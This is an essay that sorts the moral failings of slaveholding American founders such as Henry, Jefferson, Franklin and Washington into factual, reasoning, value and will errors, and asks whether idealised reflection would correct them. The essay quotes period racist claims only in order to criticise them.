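# Wrong Values or Poor Information: The Slaveholding Founders and What Idealised Reflection Would Correct

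## Four ways to go wrong: fact, reasoning, value and will

Many of the men who led the American Revolution held people in slavery, and several of them wrote that slavery was wrong. Their conduct bears on an old question in moral philosophy. When people do serious wrong for many years, do they lack information, reason badly, care about the wrong things, or fail to do what they know they should? The answer matters for any theory that relies on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. More knowledge removes false beliefs, but it is much harder to say whether it would also change bad values.

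The Virginia politician Patrick Henry is a useful first case because he admitted so frankly that he was in the wrong. In *Patrick Henry to Robert Pleasants*, written in 1773, two years before his "Liberty or Death" speech, he thanked a Quaker correspondent for a book against the slave trade. He called slavery an "Abominable Practice" and a form of tyranny at odds with both Christianity and liberty. Yet he admitted that he was the master of slaves "of my own purchase". He kept them, he explained, because of the "general inconvenience of living without them", and he said he could not justify doing so. He expected that a chance to abolish slavery would come one day. Until then, he thought, owners should treat the people they held mildly and hand down to their descendants, along with the slaves, "a pity for their unhappy Lot".

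Henry did hand down the slaves. *Enslaved People of Patrick Henry's Scotchtown* (Downey and Laird, 2022) cites tax records that show him holding 75 people in 1782. In the last five years of his life he held 67 at his Red Hill plantation and 45 on his other land nearby. It also reports that in 1786 he gave away a 41-year-old coachman named Pedro as part of a daughter's dowry. Two years later Pedro escaped and tried to get back to his family on one of Henry's estates. Henry's will of 1798 left twenty people to his wife, "her choice of them all", and divided most of the others among his children. A codicil of 1799 allowed her to free "one or two".

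The law explains part of this. Until 1782 a Virginia owner needed the government's permission to free anyone, according to Wythepedia's *George Wythe and Slavery*. In 1787 Wythe, a judge and fellow Virginian, freed most of the people he still held. Robert Pleasants, the Quaker to whom Henry had written, went further. He founded Virginia's abolition society and, as Encyclopedia Virginia recounts, sued to enforce the wills in which his father and half-brother had freed their slaves. Henry had seventeen years to use the new law, so we still need to ask where he went wrong.

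### Oedipus and Nero

Most answers start from a distinction that David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, drew in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the first appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. Hume compared two killers. Oedipus killed Laius without knowing that Laius was his father, while Nero had Agrippina killed knowing that she was his mother. Hume called the first a mistake of fact and the second a mistake of right. If someone had told Oedipus the truth in time, he would have had a reason to hold back that he could recognise at once, but Nero already knew the relevant facts.

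Hume used the pair to argue that reason alone never yields a moral verdict. We use reason to find out the facts, the relations between them and the likely results of an action. Once we know these, he held, "the understanding has no farther room to operate", and the approval or blame that follows comes from sentiment. One can use his contrast without accepting his whole theory, but it needs finer divisions. Reason can fail in two ways, since a person may believe something false, or may believe only truths and miss what follows from them. Hume also describes Nero's failure in two ways. He writes that revenge, fear or interest prevailed in Nero over duty and humanity, which suggests that Nero felt the pull of duty and overrode it. Shortly afterwards he says that flattery and a long career of crime had hardened Nero against such feelings, which would leave him little to override.

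That gives four faults:

- A factual error is a false belief about a matter that one can state without moral terms, such as what would happen to people once freed.
- A reasoning error is a failure to draw what follows from one's own beliefs and principles, or the holding of principles that conflict.
- A value error consists in caring about the wrong things, or giving them the wrong weight, in a way that true beliefs and sound reasoning would not by themselves remove.
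- Weakness of will is acting against one's own judgement of what one ought to do. Philosophers also use the Greek word *akrasia*; Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, defines an akratic action as one done in the belief that one should act differently.

The phrase "without moral terms" matters because some remarks that sound like factual claims may be moral ones, such as a slaveholder's remark that the people he held were less than human. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, argues that such remarks are seldom mistakes in biology, because speakers use "human" to mark who counts morally. If he is right, the remark expresses the slaveholder's moral view and cannot also be the factual error behind it.

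### Five owners

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how the faults differ and how they combine. Suppose that freeing an enslaved person would actually lower the owner's well-being by 30 units and raise that person's by 100. The owner multiplies the effect he expects on the other person by the weight he gives to that person's welfare, then subtracts his own loss of 30. A weight of 1 means that he counts the other person's welfare as much as his own. If the result is above zero, he judges that he should free the person.

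| Owner | Effect he expects on the other person | Weight he gives it | His total | Total once he knows the truth | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 1 | −40 | +70 | factual error |
| B | +100 | 0.2 | −10 | −10 | value error |
| C | +100 | 1 | +70, but he does not act | +70 | weakness of will |
| D | never asks | never asks | none | none | reasoning error |
| E | −10 | 0.2 | −32 | −10 | factual error and value error |

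Owner A cares about the person he holds as much as about himself, but he believes that freedom would do that person harm. If this belief were corrected, he would conclude that he should free him. Owner B knows that freedom would be worth 100 to the person he holds, but he counts it as only 20. He keeps him because doing so is worth 30 to himself, and he has no false belief to correct. Owner C concludes that he should free the person he holds but doesn't do it. Owner D holds a principle that his own slaveholding violates, perhaps that nobody may live on labour taken by force, but he applies it only to kings and his neighbours.

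Owner E is the difficult case for anyone reading old letters. He has A's false belief and B's low regard for other people, but his letters would look just like A's, because both men would write, sincerely, that freedom would ruin the people they held. A historian who showed that this belief was false would have found a real error. But correcting it would only have moved E from −32 to −10, and he would still have kept those people, so finding a false belief does not show that a person's values were sound.

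Learning the truth can also change an owner's judgment without correcting his values. With these costs and gains, an owner who knows the truth will judge that he should free someone whenever he gives that person a weight above 0.3. A man who shares A's false belief and gives the other person a weight of 0.4 has a total of −34 before correction and +10 afterwards. He changes his mind, and an observer might conclude that information had been his only problem. But he still counts the other person at less than half of himself, and if the cost of freeing rose from 30 to 50, his total would drop to −10.

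Slavery's wrongness does not depend on sums like these. Someone who holds that no person may own another, whatever the totals, can read the table as showing only what each owner weighed.

### Correcting the fact

The comparison between the two columns of totals is an example of a general test. To find out whether a false belief explains someone's moral judgement, we can imagine correcting the belief while everything else about the person stays the same, and ask whether the judgement would change. If it would, the belief explains the judgement. If not, something else does, even if the person sincerely gives the belief as his reason.

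Smyth invites readers to test this on themselves. People who argue about the death penalty often argue about whether it deters murder. Smyth expects that most would not switch sides if they learned that their opponents were right about deterrence, because retributive feeling sustains much of the support and compassion much of the opposition. His other example is a man who says he wants to exterminate cockroaches because they spread disease. If the man learned that they spread none, he would probably still want them dead, since his disgust came before the reason. Smyth concludes that the factual reason someone gives for a moral belief is only very weak evidence of what produced it.

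That is a sound warning about testimony. But his verdicts on the two cases are predictions, and the test is useful because it can give the opposite result. Smyth does not claim that explanations that appeal to factual ignorance always fail.

Nobody can run the test on the dead, so the nearest substitute is to look for moments when an owner's information or circumstances changed and see what he did next. For Henry, the law of 1782 is an imperfect example, because it made freeing people easier without correcting any of his beliefs. The condition that everything else stays the same is also hard to meet. If convenience is why a man believes that freedom would harm his slaves, he may well replace that belief with another once he loses it. The test also misses owner C, because it applies only to judgements, and his was right from the start; his fault was in his conduct.

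### What people value and what they profess

Some values rest on factual beliefs and others do not. Hume illustrates the difference with a man who is asked why he exercises. The man answers that he wants to stay healthy, and when asked why he wants health, he says that sickness is painful. When asked why he hates pain, he has no further answer. Avoiding pain is a final value for him, something he cares about for its own sake, while exercise has instrumental value as a means to health.

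A planter might likewise answer that he kept people enslaved for the sake of the crop, wanted the crop for its income, and wanted the income so that his children could live well. Only the last could be a final value. The rest depend on beliefs about what leads to what, so if he learned that hired labour paid just as well, he would lose his reason for slavery, provided that it was his real reason. A planter who enjoyed mastery for its own sake would still have a reason to keep people enslaved. Strictly speaking, then, value errors are errors in final values or in the weights people give them, while a bad instrumental value often results from a factual error.

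The values people profess can also differ from those that guide what they do. Henry professed to abhor slavery, but his letter and his last will suggest that his own convenience and his wish to provide for a large family guided him. Two of the four faults fit him badly. He applied his principle to himself in the letter, and he mentioned there only his own inconvenience, not any harm that freedom would do to the people he enslaved.

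Weakness of will and value error remain. Henry's own account points to weakness, since he praised virtue's precepts and lamented "my want of conforming to them". But the lapse lasted from 1773 until his death in 1799 and included giving Pedro away. His will opens by saying that he wrote it at his leisure and in health, which doesn't suggest a man swept along by temptation. He seems instead to have settled on putting his family's property above other people's freedom. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people can be weak about the same thing for decades, and a man with those priorities might still have meant every word of his letter.

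### Wrong and blameworthy

Whether Henry deserves blame is a separate question, since a person can have an excuse for a wrong act. In *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), Rosen argues that someone who acts from ignorance is culpable for the act only if he is culpable for the ignorance, whether he is ignorant of facts or of moral truths. Rosen's earlier *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999) describes a Sumerian lord who trades in captives and debtors in a society where nobody has ever objected to slavery. The lord knows the facts but lacks the principle that slavery is wrong, which only a "moral genius" could have found for himself. Rosen has no doubt that the lord does wrong but thinks it unreasonable to blame him. Harman disagrees. If a woman puts cyanide in a friend's coffee, blamelessly taking it for sugar, nothing in her mind could justify blaming her. A slaveholder, however, knows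 that he is enslaving someone, and Harman thinks that knowledge is enough for blame, whatever he believes about its permissibility. The dispute does not apply to Henry, because he knew the principle and called his own conduct culpable. Even if he deserves blame, that does not show which fault he had, since bad values and a weak will can both deserve it.

### Mistaken by what standard?

Calling owner B's weights an error assumes some standard that they fail to meet. According to moral realism, some moral claims are true whatever anyone's attitudes are, so B can be wrong about how much another person's welfare matters, as he might be wrong about a distance. Some realists also think that enough good reasoning would lead anyone to see how much it matters. If they are right, B's error is one of reasoning, and value errors as defined above may never occur.

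Anti-realists deny that there are such independent moral truths, so they have to find the standard in people's attitudes. They can't use B's present attitudes, because he approves of what he does. They commonly appeal instead to the attitudes he would have after correction. Smyth notes that relativists, who tie moral truth to the outlook of a person or a society, do this to avoid granting that most slaveholders in history were correct that they were entitled to own people. The appeal works only if correction would change the slaveholder's mind.

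Value extrapolation turns the same idea into a method. It means working out what people would value after idealised reflection, an imagined process of reconsidering their values with better information, more consistency and more time, and using the result as a guide. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, starts with a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because the friend would want it if he knew. In a harder case, someone bent on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to societies. In another, someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes the motive is kindness might drop the idea after seeing how much of the motive was bitterness towards the people who wear them.

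Arbital attributes one version of extrapolation to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who also proposed applying the method to humanity as a whole. This version has three directions: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control. Knowledge would correct owner A, arguments should correct owner D, and self-control might be enough to correct owner C. None of the three directly addresses owner B. He could still change if he resembles the campaigner against green shoes and would lose his low regard for other people once he saw clearly where it came from. The same entry also describes an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It makes no mistake of fact or logic, and no moral argument changes what it does. Whether slaveholders with B's weights were more like the campaigner or the paperclip maker is a question about their psychology,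 which the definition of extrapolation cannot settle.

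## What the founders believed, said and did

Letters, wills and deeds survive for many slaveholders of the founding generation, so we can compare what a man believed with what he did when acting on that belief would require him to give something up. None of the men below defended slavery as a good thing, as the South Carolina senator John C. Calhoun did in 1837. They differed mainly over what an owner who thought slavery wrong ought to do about the people he held.

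### What they could have read

John Woolman, a New Jersey Quaker, published the first part of *Some Considerations on the Keeping of Negroes* in 1754 and the second in 1762. In the second part he argued that slavery produced white contempt for Black people, because people who see others badly dressed and always doing servile work gradually come to think of them as lower by nature. Anthony Benezet, a Quaker schoolteacher in Philadelphia, taught Black children and gathered travellers' reports on African societies into books against the slave trade.

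In 1773 Patrick Henry thanked Robert Pleasants for the gift of one of Benezet's books. Henry wrote as if educated people had already settled the moral question about slavery. "Every thinking honest Man rejects it in Speculation", he wrote, but he added that few rejected it in practice.

Virginians could also read the arguments in their own newspapers. In an address in the *Virginia Gazette* of March 19, 1767, Arthur Lee pointed to slave revolts in Spain and Jamaica and called it an "infatuation" to think that Virginia would always escape them. In *To the Printer* (July 7, 1790), a letter to another Virginia paper, Pleasants found it strange that so many writers condemned freedom for Black people without trying to justify slavery.

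Enslaved people argued for their own freedom. In April 1773 Felix Holbrook, Peter Bestes and two other men in Boston wrote to Massachusetts legislators that they expected great things from men who were themselves resisting attempts to enslave them. In January 1777 Prince Hall and other Black petitioners asked the legislature for freedom as a natural right, in words close to those of the Declaration of Independence. Phillis Wheatley, who was enslaved in Boston, published *Poems on Various Subjects, Religious and Moral* in 1773, and the book made her famous, according to World History Encyclopedia's article *Notes on the State of Virginia*. Virginia planters may never have seen the petitions, but Thomas Jefferson knew Wheatley's poems, because he attacked them in print.

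### Jefferson's suspicion

Jefferson set out a plan for ending slavery and a theory about the people it would free in *Notes on the State of Virginia*, which he wrote in the early 1780s to answer a French diplomat's questions about the state. In Query XIV, he described an amendment that its drafters meant to offer when the legislature revised Virginia's laws. It would have freed everyone born into slavery after the law passed. The state would have educated these children and then sent them abroad, the women at eighteen and the men at twenty-one, with tools, seeds and weapons, to found a country under American protection. Ships would have brought in an equal number of white settlers to replace them.

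Jefferson expected readers to ask why the freed people could not stay. Part of his answer was political. He thought that white people's deep prejudices and Black people's "ten thousand recollections" of injuries would lead to a war of extermination. The rest was about race. He claimed that Black people were less beautiful than whites, needed less sleep and got over their griefs sooner. He judged them equal to whites in memory but much inferior in reason, and he doubted that one could find a Black person able to follow Euclid's geometry.

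Most of these are factual claims, and his support for them was poor. He conceded that one should make "great allowances" for the fact that most Black Americans had spent their lives at farm work. But he argued that their condition could not explain the difference, because Roman slaves had suffered worse and had still included Epictetus, Terence and Phaedrus, who were white. He called Wheatley's poems "below the dignity of criticism". He ranked Ignatius Sancho, a Black writer in London, at the bottom among English letter-writers, and even that ranking assumed that nobody else had improved the letters. Several pages into the argument, he put Black inferiority forward "as a suspicion only", writing that a general conclusion would need many observations and that this one would degrade a whole race.

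But Jefferson thought Black people were naturally equal to whites in moral character, and he blamed theft by slaves on their situation. He asked masters to consider whether a slave might justly "take a little from one, who has taken all from him", which shows that he understood slaveholding as a kind of robbery.

In *Query XVIII*, Jefferson described slavery as "the most unremitting despotism" by the master and degrading submission by the slave. He pictured a child who watches his father rage at a slave and then tries out the same rage on smaller slaves. As a motive for the system, he wrote that in a warm climate nobody will work for himself if he can make someone else do it. He wrote that he trembled for his country when he reflected that God is just. He hoped for total emancipation, but "with the consent of the masters, rather than by their extirpation".

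### Banneker's almanac

In August 1791 Jefferson received the kind of evidence he had said was missing. Benjamin Banneker, a free Black man in Maryland who had taught himself astronomy, sent him the manuscript of an almanac he had calculated for the coming year. In his letter of August 19, Banneker also rebuked Jefferson. He quoted the Declaration's words about equality and told Jefferson that he was "detaining by fraud and violence" a great many of Banneker's brethren. He urged Jefferson to give up his "narrow prejudices" and, citing Job's advice to his friends, to put himself in the place of the enslaved.

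Jefferson's letter to Banneker of August 30, 1791 was prompt and polite. He wrote that nobody wished more than he did to see "such proofs as you exhibit", and that he had sent the almanac to the Marquis de Condorcet, secretary of the Academy of Sciences in Paris. He did not answer Banneker's charge of fraud and violence. A Philadelphia printer sold both letters as a pamphlet the next year, according to the National Park Service's *The Letters of Benjamin Banneker & Thomas Jefferson*.

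In 1808 Henri Grégoire, a French bishop, sent Jefferson a book on the literature of Black authors. Jefferson's reply of February 25, 1809 was as courteous as his letter to Banneker. He hoped for "a complete refutation" of his old doubts and explained that they rested on what he had seen in Virginia, where Black people had few chances to develop their abilities. He added that whatever their talent, "it is no measure of their rights", since Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made him the lord of anyone else's person or property.

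Jefferson was less courteous in private. On October 8, 1809, he wrote to his friend Joel Barlow, an American poet, that Grégoire was a good man without judgement who had credulously collected every story he could find. Jefferson thought all these stories together were weaker evidence than the case of Banneker, which he now played down as well. Banneker had known enough spherical trigonometry to make almanacs, but Jefferson suspected that a white neighbour, Ellicott, had helped him. He added that Banneker's long letter showed "a mind of very common stature". He told Barlow that he had sent Grégoire "a very soft answer".

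Jefferson's letters to Grégoire and Barlow do not strictly contradict each other, because he insisted in both that he had only expressed a doubt. But he asked for counterexamples and then found a reason to discount each one, suggesting that Sancho might have had an editor and that Banneker might have had help.

Jefferson used Newton to argue that talent is no measure of rights, so proof of equal talent would not have changed his view that slavery was unjust. His belief in Black people's inferiority was one of several reasons he demanded that freed people leave. Without that belief, he would still have feared a race war, and he would probably still have wanted the freed slave "removed beyond the reach of mixture", as he put it in the *Notes*.

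### Six hundred people held, seven freed

According to the Monticello museum's *How many people did Thomas Jefferson own?*, Jefferson enslaved over 600 people during his life, with about 130 at Monticello, his main plantation, at any one time. He inherited about 175 people and bought fewer than twenty. Most of the others were born to enslaved women on his land. He sold more than 110 people, mainly for financial reasons, and gave 85 to family members.

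Jefferson formally freed seven of the people he enslaved, all skilled tradesmen, whom Monticello lists by name. Robert Hemmings went free in 1794 and James Hemings in 1796. Jefferson's will freed Joseph Fossett, Burwell Colbert, John Hemmings, and his sons Madison and Eston Hemings. He let three more people leave without pursuing them. All ten belonged to the same family.

Jefferson tried to make slavery milder. In the 1790s, according to Monticello, he paid some workers bonuses and looked for alternatives to the whip, and families increasingly lived in their own cabins. But public office kept him away for most of the years between 1784 and 1809, and most of his overseers ignored his instructions. In 1804 one of them whipped a young man, also named James Hemings, three times in a day. Jefferson could be severe himself. When a nailmaker named Cary nearly killed another with a hammer, Jefferson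 wanted him sold so far away that nobody at Monticello would hear of him again, as a warning to the others. When James Hubbard, who had run away repeatedly, was brought back in irons in 1812, Jefferson had him severely flogged in front of his old companions.

Two letters from 1820 show how Jefferson thought about the money he had in slaves. On April 22 he wrote to John Holmes, a politician from Maine, about the crisis over whether Missouri should enter the Union with slavery. He said that giving up his slaves would be "a bagatelle" if it could bring about a general emancipation and expatriation, but that as things stood, Americans had "the wolf by the ear" and could neither hold it nor safely let it go. About ten weeks later he told John Wayles Eppes, the widower of one of his daughters, that a woman who had a child every two years was worth more to him than the best man on the farm, because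 her children added to his capital.

One man could sincerely have written both letters. The offer in the first depended on a condition he had no reason to expect anyone to meet soon, so he lost nothing by making it. The second shows that he kept track of what he would be giving up.

In the letter to Holmes, Jefferson also argued that owners should be free to take slaves into new states. He reasoned that moving people would not enslave anyone who was free, and that spreading them over more land would make them happier and emancipation easier. Later events gave little support to this prediction. The enslaved population grew from about 1.13 million in 1810 to nearly 2 million in 1830, and between 1810 and 1860 the demands of cotton planters forced nearly a million people from their homes in the Upper South.

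Jefferson seems to have admitted a similar mistake. A visitor recalled him saying in 1822 that he and his friends had expected the 1808 ban on importing slaves to end slavery within a few years, and that they had found themselves "sadly mistaken". The visitor's account did not appear until 1863, so we should treat it with some caution. If it is accurate, Jefferson lived to learn that a belief behind his patience was false. It made little difference to what he did, since his will four years later freed only five people.

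By then debt had taken much of his freedom to act. He owed $107,000 when he died, and his heirs sold 126 people in 1827 and another 30 in 1829. Joseph Fossett and Wormley Hughes, both newly free, watched buyers take their wives and children. Debt is a real excuse for the terms of his will, but a weaker one for his conduct in the decades before it, when he had the money to rebuild his house extensively.

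### Jefferson's advice to Edward Coles

Edward Coles came from a wealthy slaveholding family in Jefferson's county. On July 31, 1814, he wrote to Jefferson that he had opposed slavery for as long as he had been able to think about rights, and that he had decided not to hold slaves, although this meant leaving Virginia, his relations and his friends. He asked the former president, then 71, to design a plan for gradual emancipation and support it publicly. Coles argued that even if the plan failed at first, Jefferson's opinion would carry more weight after his death.

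In his letter to Coles of August 25, 1814, Jefferson agreed with almost all of this but declined to help. He wrote that justice and love of country both supported the slaves' cause, but that the work was for the young and he could offer only his prayers. He advised Coles against "abandoning this property". Until something better became possible, he wrote, owners should feed, clothe and protect the people they held, and demand only as much work as free men do by choice.

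Jefferson's reasons were that people raised in slavery were "as incapable as children of taking care of themselves", that the law did not allow owners to turn them loose, and that exchanging them for other property would hand them to masters whose treatment of them Coles could not control.

Jefferson's first reason, that freedom would do harm, is the false belief held by owner A in the earlier table. His legal reason was only partly true. Since 1806 Virginia had required most newly freed people to leave the state within a year, but Coles was planning to leave with them. Jefferson's warning about other masters was sound enough, but he sold more than a hundred people himself.

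In a letter to Jefferson of September 26, 1814, Coles rejected old age as an excuse. He wrote that Benjamin Franklin had done equally hard work when he was older than Jefferson, and that young men lacked the standing to move the public on a question where only a passive sense of right opposed "habit and interest." Jefferson had passed up an earlier chance in 1796, when he was 53. His fellow Virginian St. George Tucker published a plan for gradual abolition that year, and Jefferson took no public position on it, according to Monticello (2017). That August he argued in a letter to Pleasants that enslaved people must be educated before they were freed.

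Patrick Henry failed to live by his principle but praised the Quakers for living by it, as weak-willed people often do. Jefferson, by contrast, told Edward Coles, who was ready to free the people he held, that he would be wrong to go ahead. Weakness of will is a poor explanation of Jefferson's conduct, because he does not seem to have believed that an individual owner ought to free the people he held. He condemned slavery as an institution and left its end to a future legislature. Coles could hold the same view of the institution and still think that he ought to act on it now.

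### Franklin changes his mind

Franklin's opinion of Black ability changed, and he recorded the occasion. As a printer in Philadelphia in the 1730s, he ran advertisements for slaves in his newspaper. He also printed antislavery tracts by the Quakers Ralph Sandiford and Benjamin Lay, perhaps as much for the business as out of sympathy. The Benjamin Franklin Historical Society's *Slavery and the Abolition Society* names six people his household held as slaves, among them Peter, his wife Jemima and their son Othello. It dates his slaveholding from about 1735 to 1781, though other counts differ.

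In 1757 the Pennsylvania Assembly sent Benjamin Franklin to London as its agent. There he helped the Associates of Dr. Bray, a charity that educated Black children in the colonies, choose sites for schools. Back in Philadelphia, he visited one of them. *Benjamin Franklin and Slavery, Part Two* (Liberty Fund, 2023) recounts that on 17 December 1763 he wrote to John Waring, his contact at the charity, that he had formed "a higher Opinion of the natural Capacities of the black Race". The pupils seemed to him as quick, as strong in memory and as teachable as white children. *The Bray Schools*, by bjpryor, quotes a further passage in which he wrote that he would not "undertake to justify all my prejudices, nor to account for them".

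This is one of the period's clearest cases of a corrected factual error. Franklin observed children in a classroom and believed what he saw, whereas Jefferson had looked for geometers among adults who had mostly spent their lives in the fields. Franklin also revised his published claim, made in a 1751 essay, that almost every slave was a thief by nature. In a 1769 edition, he blamed the nature of slavery instead.

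Yet the correction did not lead him to free anyone soon. If the Historical Society's dates are right, he kept people enslaved for about eighteen years after he wrote to Waring. His low opinion of Black ability may have made slavery easier for him to accept, but something else must have kept him a slaveholder after he changed his mind about that.

Franklin's public campaign against slavery came at the very end of his life. He was president of the Pennsylvania abolition society from 1787 until his death, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. On 3 February 1790 he signed a petition asking Congress to remove "this Inconsistency from the Character of the American People" and to use its full powers against the trade in human beings. The Senate took no action, according to the National Archives. A House committee reported on 5 March that the Constitution prevented Congress from acting before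 1808, and Franklin died on 17 April, aged 84. By then he no longer held anyone in slavery, and his state had passed a gradual abolition law in 1780, so he gave up far less by taking this stand than a Virginia planter would have.

Franklin also shared part of the belief that Jefferson later put to Coles. In an appeal for the abolition society, reprinted in *Essays of Benjamin Franklin*, he wrote that a slave's chains "do also fetter his intellectual faculties" and that freedom might often be a misfortune to someone who had lived under them. Jefferson treated this damage as a reason for Coles to keep the people he held, while Franklin's society treated it as a reason to raise money to teach freed people, find them work and send their children to school. The two men agreed on a good deal about what slavery did to people, so those beliefs cannot explain why their advice was so different.

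### Washington, Carter and Coles

George Washington told the financier Robert Morris in 1786 that no man living wished more sincerely than he did for a plan to abolish slavery. He did very little in public to bring one about. When Ona Judge, his wife's enslaved maid, escaped from the president's house in Philadelphia in 1796, he tried repeatedly to get her back.

The will George Washington signed in July 1799 freed the 123 people he owned at Mount Vernon, though most were to be freed only after his wife died. It provided for the old and the sick and arranged for children without parents to learn to read and write. He had no legal power to free another 153 people, who belonged to the estate of Martha Washington's first husband. He explained the delay by saying that members of the two groups had married one another, and that freeing only some of them during Martha's lifetime would cause great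 pain.

That was a real difficulty, but the arrangement also let him keep the benefit of their labour for life and left the loss to his heirs. Martha Washington freed the people he had enslaved early, on 1 January 1801.

Robert Carter III, one of the richest planters in Virginia, had sat on the colonial governor's council. He became a Baptist in the 1770s and later followed the Swedish mystic Emanuel Swedenborg. In August 1791, the month Banneker wrote to Jefferson, Carter signed a deed of gift that set a timetable for freeing more than 450 people at his own expense. He explained that he had been convinced for some time that keeping them in slavery was contrary to religion and justice. He went ahead with the plan even though some of his white neighbours objected.

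Coles left for Illinois in the spring of 1819. On a boat on the Ohio River, he told the people travelling with him that they were free, and he later gave each head of a family 160 acres of land. He became the state's second governor.

Carter and Coles belonged to Jefferson's class, lived under the same laws, and had no facts about slavery that he lacked. Their conduct shows that a Virginia owner could free people if he was willing to bear the loss. But their circumstances differed from Jefferson's. Carter did not have his debts, and Coles was unmarried and held far fewer people. We can't know what either man would have done if he had owed $107,000, as Jefferson did.

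### Which faults the evidence supports

Historians disagree about how much of Jefferson's antislavery talk he meant. Monticello's historians think he knew slavery was wrong, believed it had to end, and rationalised his own part in it through paternalistic racism. Annette Gordon-Reed and Peter Onuf, in *Most Blessed of the Patriarchs* (2016), also take seriously his picture of himself as a benevolent master, without endorsing it. Henry Wiencek is much more suspicious, and argues in *Master of the Mountain* (2012) that Jefferson's opposition to slavery faded once he had worked out how much he gained from the births of enslaved children.

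This disagreement affects how much of Jefferson's conduct we can attribute to poor information rather than wrong values. If he was sincere, his false beliefs about what freedom would do may have had some influence on him. If Wiencek is right, those beliefs were mostly excuses, and his values explain more of what he did.

There is less dispute about Henry, who accused himself. Milestone Documents' *Patrick Henry* describes him as aware that he was unwilling to make the financial sacrifice that ending slavery would require. This leaves open whether his will was weak or his priorities were wrong.

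The ratings in the table are judgements about the years when each man still held people in slavery. "Strong" means that his own words or his conduct over a long period are evidence of the fault, and there is little evidence against it. A false belief counts as a factual error even if correcting it would probably not have changed what he did.

| Man | Factual error | Reasoning error | Value error | Weakness of will |
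|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferson | Strong, but weak as an explanation of his conduct | Moderate: he asked for counterexamples and discounted each one | Moderate to strong: he put racial separation and his own wealth ahead of other people's freedom | Weak: he advised Coles against acting |
| Henry | Weak: he offered no false belief as an excuse | Weak: he applied his principle to himself | Moderate: he put convenience and his family's property first for decades | Moderate: he confessed to it |
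| Franklin | Strong until 1763: he admitted his prejudices | Weak | Moderate: he kept people after he had corrected his opinion of their abilities | Weak: he left no confession like Henry's |
| Washington | Weak | Weak | Moderate: he pursued Ona Judge and kept his people until he died | Moderate: he wished for abolition and put off acting |
| Carter | Weak | Weak | Weak to moderate: he changed course after religious conversion | Weak: he was convinced "for some time" before he acted |
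| Coles | None | None | None | Very weak: he put off leaving Virginia until 1819, partly because of bad health |

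## The case that poor information was to blame

Franklin and Jefferson both held false beliefs about Black people's abilities. Many philosophers think that beliefs like these account for much of the moral error of the past, so that slaveholders differed from us mainly in what they took the facts to be. According to this non-moral ignorance explanation, people held a false moral belief because they had false beliefs about non-moral facts. Applied to slavery, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

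1. Defenders of slavery held false factual beliefs.
2. Those beliefs led them to think that slavery was permissible.
3. If they had learned the truth, they would have stopped thinking so.
4. Their basic values were therefore the same as ours.

Hardly anyone disputes that the founders held these false beliefs, but it is harder to show that the beliefs caused their moral errors. A founder's false belief may have had nothing to do with his moral view. Or it may have produced the view, which he then kept out of habit after learning that the belief was false.

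Even if learning the truth would have changed his mind, he may not have shared our values. The owner in the earlier example would have changed his mind too, though he gave another person's welfare a weight of only 0.4.

### Why realists want the explanation

Smyth collects passages from philosophers who defend the explanation, and their claims differ greatly in strength. David Brink wrote in 1989 that "many" real moral disagreements depend on disagreements about non-moral facts. Russ Shafer-Landau wrote in 2003 that agreement on the facts would remove "a great deal" of moral disagreement, though he also blamed mistakes about which means serve which ends. Richard Boyd made the strongest claim, writing in 1988 that agreement on non-moral issues would eliminate "almost all" disagreement on the moral questions that come up in ordinary life. If Boyd is right, we can presume that slavery was a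 case of poor information before reading any of the founders' letters, but Brink's claim is too weak to support that presumption.

All three are moral realists, and realists have a special reason to want this explanation. They usually hold that sincere people who think under good conditions will probably find the moral truth. Yet societies in which people thought sincerely about right and wrong accepted slavery. A realist who is sure that slavery is wrong has to explain what went wrong in those people's thinking but not in his own.

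Smyth illustrates the difficulty in an earlier paper, *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error* (2017). A woman looks at a stick in an aquarium, judges that it is bent, and trusts her judgement because human eyesight is reliable. Then she meets 10,000 people with normal sight who think the stick is straight. She can no longer defend her belief by appealing to human eyesight, because they used it too. She has to find some difference between herself and them.

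Poor information would explain the founders' error without casting doubt on our own moral judgement, because we know things about human abilities that a planter in 1780 didn't. Other explanations are less reassuring. Boyd also blames class interest for past moral error, and Brink blames self-interest, but Smyth replies that neither has shown that modern people are freer of these influences.

### Aristotle's natural slaves

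Ralph Wedgwood, another philosopher, applied the explanation directly to slavery in 2014, using Aristotle as his example. Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature because they can follow another person's reasoning but can't run their own lives. According to Wedgwood, this view rested on a non-moral belief that non-Greeks were so mentally inferior to Greeks that living as the Greeks' slaves was good for them. Researchers have since refuted that belief, so Wedgwood sees no deep moral disagreement between Aristotle and us.

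Smyth complains that Wedgwood treats it as obvious, without offering evidence, that the belief about non-Greeks produced the belief about slavery. He also spells out the moral principle that we share with Aristotle on Wedgwood's account, which is that more intelligent beings should control the lives of those below some threshold of intelligence, if only because the latter can't secure their own well-being.

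We do accept guardians for small children and for adults with severe dementia, but a guardian has to act for the good of the person in his care and may not sell that person or live on his labour. If non-Greeks had really been as Aristotle described them, our principles would have called for guardians rather than masters. Aristotle wrote elsewhere in the *Politics* that a master rules chiefly for his own advantage and only incidentally for the slave's.

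This suggests a second test. Besides correcting a man's false belief, we can suppose that the belief was true and ask whether our own values would then lead us to his conclusion. If they would not, the disagreement is at least partly about values. Aristotle's case for natural slavery would collapse if he learned the truth about non-Greeks, but it would not persuade us even if he had been right about them.

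### Three beliefs to correct

American defenders of slavery, and many of its half-hearted critics, relied on three sorts of factual belief. One was that Black people had inferior natural abilities, as Jefferson suspected in the *Notes*. The moral philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse thinks that false beliefs about intellectual capacity explain much racist and sexist opinion. But anyone who justifies slavery by lower ability must also believe that ability determines who may own whom, and few people today would accept that even if the claim about ability were true.

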